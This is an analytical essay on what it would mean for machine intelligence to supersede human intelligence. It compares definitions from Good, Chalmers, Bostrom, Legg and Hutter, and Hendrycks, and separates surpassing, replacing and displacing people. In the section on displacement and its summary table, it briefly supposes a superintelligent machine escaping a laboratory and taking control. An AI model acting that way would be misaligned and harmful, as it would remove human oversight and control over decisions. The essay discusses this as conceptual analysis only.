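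Another option is to count only tasks of economic or scientific interest. The survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) asked experts about machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Under this definition, people could still outperform machines in a large minority of professions. Many jobs also require things other than intelligence, such as steady hands or a client's trust, so a machine could be more intelligent than every human and still be worse at nursing.

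The Kardashev-style scale turns the idea of coverage into a formula. It groups tasks into families and, for each family, computes

m = (machine's mean score − experts' mean score) / (s / √n),

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the score differences. The machine counts as superhuman in a family if m reaches a threshold such as 2, and coverage is the share of families in which it does. At the top level, called AAI-5, it must surpass groups of experts in every family. AAI-5 also requires continuing self-improvement, so it demands more than the intelligence-based definition.

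The margin m mostly measures how sure we can be that the machine is ahead, rather than how far ahead it is. If the machine leads by 0.01 on average and s is 0.1, it fails with 25 tasks, where m is 0.5, but passes with 400, where m is 2. This is fine for a definition in which any lead is enough, but it would not be a good test of Good's "far surpass".

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using any list of tasks, because the possible skills are endless, and proposes looking at how quickly a system can learn a new one. It defines "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human domain. The paper also objects to anchoring benchmarks to human performance, although its own definition uses humans as a standard.

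The proposal also raises the question of whether to judge machines by their present performance or by what they could learn to do. One machine might beat people at 95% of tasks today but be unable to learn the rest, while another beats them at 60% and could learn any of the others within a week. The first is ahead on present performance, and the second on what it could learn to do. Tasks that people can't do at all are less useful for judging whether machines have surpassed people, because anyone who wants machines to win could add as many as they like.

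The table shows how the different wordings fill the blanks.

| Wording | Humans | Machines | Tasks | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, AI | Average human | One system | One overall measure | None, a tie is enough |
| Chalmers, AI+ | Most intelligent individual | One system | One overall measure | Any |
| Chalmers, AI++ | Most intelligent individual | One system | One overall measure | As large as that person's lead over a mouse |
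| Good | Best individual at each activity | One machine | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Bostrom | Best brains in each field | One intellect, possibly a network | Practically every field | "Much" |
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | Every individual | Machine intelligence | Most professions | "Greatly" |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Best possible large group | One system | Virtually all tasks | Any |
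| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Groups of experts | One agent | Every family tested | Statistically significant |

### The same machines, four dates

An invented example shows how much the human baseline matters. It uses tests in mathematics, medicine and law that have no maximum score. In 2030 the best machine scores 0 on all three, and it then gains 10 points a year in mathematics, 5 in medicine and 4 in law. An average adult scores 20 on each test. The most intelligent individual scores 80 in mathematics, 50 in medicine and 40 in law. The best expert in each field scores 100, and humanity working together scores 200 on each test. The table gives the year in which the machine matches each human score, after which it is ahead.

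| Baseline | Mathematics | Medicine | Law | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 2032 | 2034 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Most intelligent individual | 2038 | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Best expert in each field | 2040 | 2050 | 2055 | 2055 |
| Humanity working together | 2050 | 2070 | 2080 | 2080 |

If the machine has to lead in all three fields, the Singularity comes in 2035, 2040, 2055 or 2080, depending on which humans it is compared with. In 2060, four people who each chose a different comparison could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the Singularity had happened. The date also depends on which tasks and machines are compared. If leading in two of the three fields were enough, the machine would pass humanity in 2070 instead of 2080. If many copies working together scored 50% higher than a single copy, they would pass humanity in all three fields in 2063.

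These gaps are wide because the machine improves steadily. If its scores doubled every year, it would go from 20 points to 200 in a little over three years, and the choice of baseline would hardly matter. This may be why people who expect very fast progress seldom specify one.

### Whether speed counts

A machine that thinks no better than a person but a million times faster does about 114 years of thinking in an hour. As with the fast upload, Chalmers would not call it more intelligent, and Vinge would call it only weakly superhuman. Vinge allowed that his dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up, but the improvement would then come from the rewiring. He also thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, which would take little more than a day at a million times human speed.

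Many tasks have deadlines, so speed affects how well a system does them. A competent mathematician who thought fast enough to fit a century of work into a week would probably prove more theorems that week than a brilliant one working at normal speed. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, which includes what a system produces before a deadline. He can therefore keep speed out of the comparison only if the tasks have no time limit, or if the limit is measured on each system's own clock.

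Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki summarises the first as the ability to do what "a typical human mind can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, describe the third form as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent".

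These forms of superintelligence do not all pass the same baseline. A speed superintelligence has the abilities of a typical mind, so if speed doesn't count, it is AI on Chalmers's scale but not necessarily AI+. A collective superintelligence has to outperform existing institutions as well as individuals, if institutions count as cognitive systems. *Superintelligence 5* describes a quality superintelligence as able to do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, but not necessarily better or faster at those they can. If the task list contains only things that people can do, a quality superintelligence might not pass any human baseline.

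Bostrom argues that each form could eventually produce the others. For instance, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. In his terms, the three differ in "direct reach", meaning what they can do themselves, but have the same "indirect reach". The date of the crossing depends on direct reach, because a machine that could one day build something more intelligent than people has not yet surpassed them itself.

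In Hutter's virtual world, everything speeds up equally and the inhabitants notice no change in themselves. If they looked outside, they would see people getting slower, "but not dumber". Outsiders could record the society for a while and study it in slow motion, falling further behind, but eventually their equipment would fail to keep up and they could measure only coarse statistical properties. What looked like noise to them might still be full of meaning, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data.

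So observers inside and outside the society could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether machines had overtaken humans. The society would soon beat every human on a test timed by an outside clock, but its members would score as they always had if the test were timed by their own clock. Anyone claiming that machines have superseded people therefore needs to specify which clock they are using, at least when the machines' main advantage is speed.

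Slowing down a recording of the machines may help show, roughly, whether they think better than people or only faster. If people can follow the recording at human speed, the machines may only be faster. If it still baffles them, the machines may be thinking in ways that people can't, or they may just be using an unfamiliar language. Hutter expects outsiders to be able to follow such recordings if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, but he thinks humans are probably not that close.

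### The moving baseline

People may also change as machines improve. In 1965 Good expected the best intellectual work to come from close partnerships between people and machines until someone built an ultraintelligent machine. In chess, for instance, the machine would supply speed and accuracy and the person would supply imagination. Vinge later suggested letting such teams enter chess tournaments. If these partnerships count as human, the human baseline rises as the machines improve.

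If the human baseline includes people assisted by machines, it may rise so fast that machines can never pass it. A person with the best available machine can repeat its answers, so the pair should do at least as well as the machine alone, provided that the person knows when not to overrule it. Machines could then overtake assisted humans only where people slowed them down or wrongly overruled them. In Hutter's view, this kind of partnership is only a temporary way for people to keep up. If an augmented brain's intelligence exploded, the growth would come from its artificial part, and the biological part would end up superfluous. A baseline that counts the whole system as human would hide that change.

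Chalmers avoids the problem by stipulating a baseline of "current human standards" and counting people with brain implants or technologically extended minds as artificial. A sufficiently intelligent person with an implant is then AI+, whereas the strict reading of "machine" excludes that person. His rule prevents human enhancement from postponing the crossing and human decline from causing it. If people relied on AI so much that they forgot how to do mathematics, machines could overtake them without improving, but would be no closer to the fixed baseline.

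The choice of date remains arbitrary. Chalmers was writing in 2010, and it's unclear why the standards of that year should matter more than those of 1950 or 2100. Suppose better schools and gene therapy made everyone far more intelligent than people are today, and machines reached a level between the two. Machines would have passed the human level of 2010, so the Singularity would have happened, even though every living person was still more intelligent than any machine.

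The line between a person and their tools is also arbitrary. Chalmers counts systems with nonbiological cognitive components as artificial, which on a generous reading includes Vinge's PhD holder with a workstation. It might also include a mathematician with pencil and paper. Good recalls that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman suggested in 1946 that a colleague might use an electronic computer as "rough paper", and ordinary rough paper is nonbiological too. If using paper makes a person artificial, the human baseline is an unaided brain, and hardly anyone does their best mathematics that way. If paper is allowed but computers are not, the comparison still needs a rule for tools in between, such as slide rules.

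## Whether intelligences can be ranked on one scale

The inequality M(t) > H assumes that intelligence is a property people and machines both have, and that one ordering covers both. Without such an ordering, nobody can affirm or deny that machine intelligence has superseded human intelligence. Chalmers admits that without this assumption AI+ "does not even make sense". The DT Next article about Altman's remark rejects the assumption, holding that humans and machines are not progressing along a single scale.

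The definition only requires that the best machine can be placed above or below the chosen human baseline. It doesn't require a scale like temperature, on which equal steps mean equal amounts, or a ranking of every pair of minds, such as an octopus and a chess program. But even comparing the machine with the baseline is hard when the machine is better at some things and worse at others.

### The general factor

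In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews a century of research that has found the same pattern across many tests, populations and cultures. Spearman explained the pattern by a single underlying quantity he called g, for general intelligence. g is often calculated as the first principal component of a set of test scores, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between people. It typically accounts for 40–60% of that variation, so even a perfect measure of g would leave about half of the differences in scores unexplained.

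Psychologists agree much more about the correlations than about their cause. Spearman thought of g as "mental energy", and others have identified it with mental processing speed or a particular brain network. In one rival theory, different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, so scores would correlate even without a single underlying ability. In another, abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more history. If either rival is right, g summarizes test scores without causing them, much as a stock-market index summarizes share prices.

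All of these explanations appeal to something people have in common, such as the same kind of brain or a similar childhood, and a machine may have none of these things. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. Chalmers accepts that the correlations found within humans need not hold across non-human systems.

Krakauer looked for a general factor in AI by treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 had complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Among those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, far more than in humans. But later models are better at nearly everything, which by itself makes scores correlate. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the share fell to 77%. Scores may also correlate because developers train their models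 on much the same text and tune them for the same benchmarks.

The evidence for the "fall" in the paper's title is weaker. On a set of four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to release models specialised for reasoning. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few to confirm a change. When he recalculated the share after adding each model in order of release, it stayed above 90%.

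Even if one general factor accounted for all differences in ability among people, and another did so among machines, that would not put the two groups on one scale. Suppose that every person scores the same in mathematics as in physical planning, and that every machine scores three times as high in mathematics as in planning. Within each group, you can calculate either score from the other, so the two are perfectly correlated. But a machine that scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning is better at mathematics and worse at planning than a person who scores 50 in both. We can rank people and machines separately, but those two rankings aren't enough to determine a combined one.

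### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a measure that doesn't depend on human tests at all. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following:

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
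- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
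- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

In one of their environments, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time. If they are biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess. An agent gets a high Υ by picking up regularities like this in a huge number of environments.

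Deep Blue gets a very low Υ. It would collect almost all the available reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue fails everywhere else. Legg and Hutter calculate that even a crude learner that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would rank above it. That seems right for a measure of general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to do the same.

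*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The problems that people care about most, such as running a hospital, take very long programs to describe, so the weights make them count for almost nothing next to short abstract puzzles. A machine could therefore overtake people in universal intelligence while remaining worse at most of what they do each day.

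The measure also cannot be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to base a practical test on it.

A more basic difficulty is that program length depends on the language. A game that takes thousands of bits to describe in one language might take a few bits in another that has the game built in. K therefore depends on a "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter reply that the choice hardly matters, because a translator with a fixed length of c bits can convert programs for one machine into programs for another. Switching machines therefore adds at most c bits to any program, and they expect c to be small for reasonable machines.

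But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of c bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^c, or about a million for 20 bits. Changing the reference machine can therefore reverse a ranking, even with only two environments. Suppose agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, and agent B's rewards are the reverse. If the environments' descriptions are 1 bit and 3 bits long, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, and A leads by 0.475 to 0.2125. On a reference machine that swaps the two lengths, B leads by the same margin. An agent is sure to lead on every reference machine only if it does at least as well as the other in every environment and better in some.

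### Learning efficiency and optimization power

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. As Krakauer reports, he argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it masters situations very different from its past experience with little built-in knowledge and little practice. If a person learns a new board game in two hours, and a program needs ten thousand hours of play to reach the same standard, they are equally skilled, but the person learns more efficiently.

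This fits a finding by Ilić and Gignac, whom Krakauer also cites. They analysed 591 language models and concluded that the models' scores showed achievement rather than intelligence, with little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems. Their article dates from 2024, so it doesn't cover the reasoning models that came later.

The main objection to Chollet's measure is that the result depends on how much prior knowledge and experience counts as practice, and nobody knows how to count it fairly. The person who learned the game in two hours had a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and decades of dealing with objects, rules and opponents. A language model has been trained on far more text than any human could read, but it may never have moved a piece on a board.

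Whether machine intelligence has superseded human intelligence also depends on whether learning efficiency counts. A machine might beat every human at every task after reading a million times as much as any of them, and still learn less efficiently than a bright ten-year-old. On Chollet's measure, it would not have passed human intelligence. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar question, whether a young child who learns quickly is as intelligent as an adult who makes fewer mistakes. They point out that solving a problem at once may only show experience, and that solving it eventually may only show the patience to try every possible answer.

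Yudkowsky favours another proposal, which defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power is a system's ability to steer events towards outcomes it prefers, and it can be measured in bits. If only one in 1,024 possible bridge designs is as good as the one an engineer found, the engineer exerted 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If the search took two hours, the engineer's intelligence by this definition is 5 bits an hour.

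Dividing by resources excludes brute force, but it can also rank the more capable system lower. Suppose a machine runs for 100 hours and finds a one-in-a-million design, worth about 20 bits. Its design is far better than the engineer's, but it scores only 0.2 bits an hour. The choice of resource also affects the ranking. The machine may score higher per hour while the brain scores higher per unit of electricity, and there is no obviously right way to convert between hours and electricity.

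Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* raises the related question of whether a program is more intelligent than one that behaves identically but more slowly. If efficiency is part of intelligence, the faster program is more intelligent, which Chalmers would deny. Hutter doesn't settle the question, but he notes that many algorithms produce better answers with more computing power, which makes speed hard to separate from intelligence.

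### A score built from human tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to Legg and Hutter and starts from human psychology. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from factor analyses of human test scores. The theory places g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper adapts ten broad abilities for machines, makes each worth 10% of the total score, and counts an AI that scores 100% as an AGI.

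| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

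The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could learn something in one session and recall it in a later one. Developers get around this by giving a model very long documents or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give an illusion of generality. The scores don't cover the newer models that OpenAI and its competitors have released since these tests.

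*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for building on a century of test construction and for stating exactly which humans it compares machines with. But the paper finds one important ambiguity in whether a machine qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

A deeper problem is that the tests were designed for humans. Psychologists usually ask people to repeat a string of digits because those who do well at it tend to do well at other things. If those correlations don't hold in machines, a machine's score may show only how well it repeats digits. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing many abilities separately, but they still rely on the pattern of correlations in humans to decide which abilities to test and how to group them.

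The score also stops at 100%. A model that matches a good student in mathematics and a model that is better than every living mathematician would both get the full 10% for mathematics. The test could therefore help to show that machines had reached the level of the average adult, or somewhat higher, but not that they had passed the best expert in each field. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they want to measure human-level AI and define superintelligence separately.

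They also warn that the total can mislead. An AI could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total.

### One profile, several totals

Suppose the best human at each of four tasks scores 100. A machine scores 140 in mathematics, 130 in coding, 70 in learning new games and 40 in physical planning. Whether it has passed the human baseline depends on how we combine the scores.

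| Rule | Machine | Human baseline | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 95 | 100 | Human |
| Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 | 119 | 100 | Machine |
| Geometric mean (fourth root of the product) | 84 | 100 | Human |
| Lowest score only | 40 | 100 | Human |
| Dominance | – | – | Neither |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. Here neither side dominates, so dominance can't be used to rank them.

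The weights of 0.4 and 0.1 might suit a software company, and equal weights might suit someone who wants a household robot. If mathematics and coding have the same weight as each other, and so do the other two tasks, the machine is ahead whenever mathematics and coding together get more than 56.25% of the total weight. No fact about the machine determines whether they should get more than that. We could weight the tasks by how much time people spend on them or what employers pay for them, but then we would be measuring usefulness to people at a particular time.

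GPT-5's overall score similarly depends on how its individual scores are averaged. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a system could look general while having no long-term memory. He instead raises the scores to a power p, averages them, and takes the p-th root, repeating this for different values of p. The result is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Lower values of p make weak scores count for more. His measure averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1.

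GPT-5 gets 58% with the ordinary mean (one point above the published total), 16% with the geometric mean and 24% on Fourati's measure. The 16% depends on how zeros are treated, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶. Using 10⁻³ instead would have roughly doubled the 16%. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30% of full marks would add only 3 points to the ordinary mean but would lift the geometric mean to about 54%.

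Fourati argues for a strict measure because human abilities depend on one another, so poor working memory limits reasoning, and because the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole. Such dependence is plausible for memory and reasoning but less plausible for every pair of abilities, since a mathematician who can't tell two musical notes apart may still be excellent at mathematics. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage on any test depends on how hard its designers made it.

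### What rescaling changes

Even if everyone agreed on a single overall measure, stretching or compressing it would change how far ahead a machine is, as with AI++, but not whether it is ahead. Identifying a crossing therefore requires only an ordinal scale, which gives the order but not the distances, like finishing positions in a race.

Calling a machine "far above" humans requires more than a ranking. If the best human scores 100 and a machine scores 1,000, the machine has ten times the human's score on the original scale, a hundred times after squaring and one and a half times after taking logarithms. Whether it counts as an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense, or as AI++ on Chalmers's scale, depends on which of these ratios we use.

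*Can Intelligence Explode?* describes a hypothetical chess program whose intelligence at time t is t, on a scale where perfect play scores 1. The program improves steadily and reaches perfection at t = 1, with no explosion. If intelligence is instead measured as 1/(1 − I), where I is the old score, the program scores 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The graph now has a singularity, although the games are the same. Hutter considers the original scale more plausible, because a program that improves by 0.001 gets only a tiny bit better, but he admits that this argument is hard to make rigorous.

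Rescaling can also turn an infinite limit into a finite one. In Kendiukhov's "strong singularity", machine intelligence A goes to infinity while human intelligence stays at 100. If we replace every score x with 1 − 1/x, humans are at 0.99 and the machines approach 1, so the machines still pass the human level but their scores stay finite. Kendiukhov preferred the strong form because it avoids arguments about measurement, but its infinity depends on the choice of scale, unlike the weak form's crossing of the human level.

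However, rescaling is harmless only if we apply it to the overall measure. In the four-task example, suppose the examiners re-mark the mathematics test so that the machine's score rises from 140 to 200, while the best human stays at 100. The order in mathematics is unchanged, but the machine's average under equal weights rises from 95 to 110, putting it ahead overall. Averaging assumes that a point in mathematics is worth the same as a point in physical planning, and ordinal scores give no basis for that. Dominance depends only on the order within each task, so re-marking that preserves this order doesn't affect it.

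### Chalmers's reply: the capacities G and H

To answer people who doubt that "intelligence" names any single thing, Chalmers argues from specific capacities instead. He uses G for a capacity that amplifies itself and H for a capacity that we care about and that is correlated with G. He suggests, for example, that G could be programming ability and H some particular reasoning ability.

His formal argument has three conditions:

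1. People can create systems with more G than people have.
2. Among those systems and their successors, an increase in G always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. This is the proportionality thesis, applied to one capacity.
3. G "loosely tracks" H, which means that for any level of H there is some level of G high enough to guarantee it.

If these conditions hold, and nothing stops the systems from using their abilities, G and H will both rise far above human levels. If we can build a program that is 10% better at programming than we are, then by the second condition it can build one at least 10% better than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, programming ability has grown more than a hundredfold. H may grow more slowly. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73 generations.

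Chalmers shows that weaker conditions would also work. It would be enough for the correlations to hold for one type of system that we can build, rather than for every possible system. G could also correlate with the ability to create systems with H, rather than with H itself. For example, better programmers may not be happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems.

The rescaling problem still partly applies to this argument, because the second condition is about proportions, which depend on the scale. If we measure programming ability on a scale with a maximum of 1, it can't keep growing by 10%, even if the programs keep getting better in the same way. Chalmers requires only that a measure put systems in the right order, though he adds that one might also want its degrees to match degrees of the capacity. His argument probably needs this stronger requirement to be interesting.

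Appealing to G and H defends the forecast of an explosion better than it defends the intelligence-based definition. Someone who thinks there is no such thing as intelligence can still expect programming and reasoning to improve far beyond human levels, but they can't say that machine intelligence has superseded human intelligence, because that claim relies on the notion they reject. Replacing "intelligence" with a particular capacity would create a separate Singularity for chess, arithmetic and every other capacity, and several of these would have happened decades ago.

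Machines could be ranked above people without an agreed scale if they were at least as good at every capacity that anyone cares about and better at some, because they would then be ahead on any positive weighting of those capacities. An explosion of G could produce such machines if G correlated loosely with all of those capacities. Chalmers treats the strength of such correlations as an open question and suspects that a measure of intelligence might correlate better with calculation than with wisdom.

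The definition therefore gives a clear answer only when one side dominates. Otherwise, the answer depends on how the tasks are weighted. The period in which neither side dominates could be short or very long. In the four-task example, it began when the machine first beat the best human at mathematics or coding, and it will last until the machine catches up at both learning new games and physical planning.

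### Room above the human level

All of this assumes that there is room for a machine to be more intelligent than people. *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, by the computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom, gives a reason to doubt how much room there is. It defines three levels of intelligence, each an ideal that real minds approximate. "Immediate intelligence" means choosing the best actions given what one senses, remembers and wants. "Cumulative intelligence" adds learning over a lifetime, and "full-spectrum intelligence" adds language, self-awareness, feelings, cooperation and several other things. Under this definition, a superhuman intelligence approximates the ideal better than humans do, but no mind can surpass it.

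How much the ceiling matters depends on how close people are to it. If humans are at 80% of the ideal, two successive 10% improvements take machines to 96.8%, and a third would exceed 100%. If humans are at 1%, there is room for 48 such improvements. Rosenbloom does not estimate the human percentage, and he presents his doubt as a personal impression.

Chalmers sees little reason to think that people are near a limit, and says it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached one. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* reaches a similar conclusion using universal intelligence, a scale whose maximum belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but machines might get closer and closer to it. Hutter considers whether people are already close to the top of this scale, since behaviour that looks irrational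 often makes sense once we understand what the person wanted. He doubts it but can't rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he finds no good argument that the sequence ends with us.

A ceiling on performance would stop machines from surpassing people only if people had already reached it. In chess, people were far enough from perfect play for machines to surpass them. At noughts and crosses, an attentive adult already plays perfectly, so a machine can never do better than draw against them. For a ceiling to prevent machines from ever superseding human intelligence, people would already have to do most mental tasks as well as they can be done.

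## Surpassed, replaced or displaced: three senses of "superseded"

In everyday English, to supersede something usually means to take its place, as a new edition of a textbook supersedes the old one. "Machine intelligence has superseded human intelligence" could be a claim about ability, about who does the work, or about who is in charge. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

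### A condition for each sense

Machines *surpass* people at a set of tasks when the best machine does them better than the chosen human baseline. They *replace* people at a task when people stop doing it and give it to machines. They *displace* people from a decision when machines make it and people can no longer overrule them without losses too great to bear.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that diagnoses illness more accurately than any of its doctors. The program has surpassed the doctors, but it replaces nobody until the hospital uses it. If the managers let it make every diagnosis, it replaces the doctors at that task, but the managers could go back to the doctors next month. Thirty years later, perhaps nobody can diagnose a patient without such a program. People would then have to accept the program's diagnoses, because switching it off would kill many patients. The program would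 have displaced people from those decisions.

The condition includes cost because an off switch is not enough if using it would do too much harm. In a passage that Danaylov quotes, Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist who called for a revolution against industrial society, described how this situation could arise without machines seizing power. People hand over more and more decisions because machines make better ones, until the system is too complex for people to run. By then, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

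### Chess

Chess is the clearest case of machines surpassing people without displacing them. Vinge wrote in 1993 that programs could already play better than almost all humans, so they had passed the average adult but not the best individual. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, but an upgraded version won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence of superior ability, but in 2006 the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2, and the gap has grown since.

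Chess ratings give a rough idea of how far machines have surpassed humans at the game. In the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points a game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw ½. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, in 2014, and rating lists for chess programs put the best of them above 3500. A gap of 618 points gives an expected score of about 0.028, equivalent to one draw and 17 losses in every 18 games. The programs earn their ratings mainly against one another, so the two scales may not match exactly, but few people doubt that the programs would win.

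For some years, a person working with a chess program could still beat a program alone. Kasparov organised the first high-level match between such teams in 1998, five years after Vinge suggested letting them enter tournaments. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also used programs. The amateurs were much weaker players, but they were good at deciding which program to consult and when to distrust it.

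That advantage has since shrunk or vanished. Top-level correspondence chess games, in which players have days for each move and may use any program they like, now almost always end in draws. We would expect this if people no longer added much, but also if chess is a draw when both sides play well.

People still play chess and run the game. Gukesh Dommaraju won the world title in December 2024, 27 years after Deep Blue's victory, and the International Chess Federation forbids players to consult a program during its over-the-board games. Programs have taken over much of the analysis of positions and help officials catch cheats, but people decide what counts as cheating and what to do about it. Machines have thus surpassed people at chess and replaced them in part of the work around it, but have not displaced them from any decision about how the game is run.

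The same may not hold everywhere. Chess spectators want to see people compete, so a better machine doesn't replace a grandmaster, but someone who commissions a bridge mostly wants a good bridge. A chess program also has no influence outside the game.

### Replacement by a cheaper machine

A machine can take over a person's work without being better at it. Suppose a translator charges £100 for an instruction manual and makes 2 mistakes, while a program costs £1 and makes 10. If each mistake costs the publisher £5 in complaints, the translator costs £110 in total and the program £51, so the publisher uses the program even though it is less accurate. If each mistake costs £20, as it might in a manual for a medical device, the translator costs £140 and the program £201, so the translator keeps the job. The program is cheaper overall when each mistake costs less than about £12.

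Cost can also keep machines from replacing people. In his 1965 paper, Good answered the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". The filmmaker Barrat reprints the passage in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. Such a machine would match human intelligence without replacing anyone. In a 1962 essay, Good had predicted that intelligent machines would cause unemployment by designing "low-grade robots". These robots would take people's jobs without being highly intelligent themselves.

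Vinge expected machines to start replacing workers before they surpassed human intelligence. He listed the automation of "higher and higher level jobs" among the symptoms of an approaching Singularity, with truly productive work left to an ever smaller elite. If he was right about the order, mass unemployment could be a sign that machines will soon surpass human intelligence, but it would not show that they had already done so.

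Displacement doesn't require superior intelligence either. A system could launch missiles whenever a sensor detects a nuclear explosion, with nobody able to call it off. It would be no more intelligent than a smoke alarm, but people would no longer decide whether to launch. A machine could also displace people without first replacing them, for instance by escaping from a laboratory that had never put it to work.

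| Case | Surpassed? | Replaced? | Displaced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing championship chess | Yes | No | No |
| The cheap translation program | No | Yes | No |
| The hospital program in its first year of use | Yes | Yes | No |
| The automatic missile launcher | No | Yes | Yes |
| A superintelligent machine that escapes and takes control | Yes | Not at first | Yes |

### How writers move from one sense to another

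Alan Turing described two of these relations in 1951 without saying how one leads to the other. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) imagined machines more intelligent than us. Even if we could keep them "in a subservient position", perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought we should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. The computer scientist Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, rightly quotes this as an early warning about superintelligence, but the machines in it have only surpassed us, and we are humbled because we are second best.

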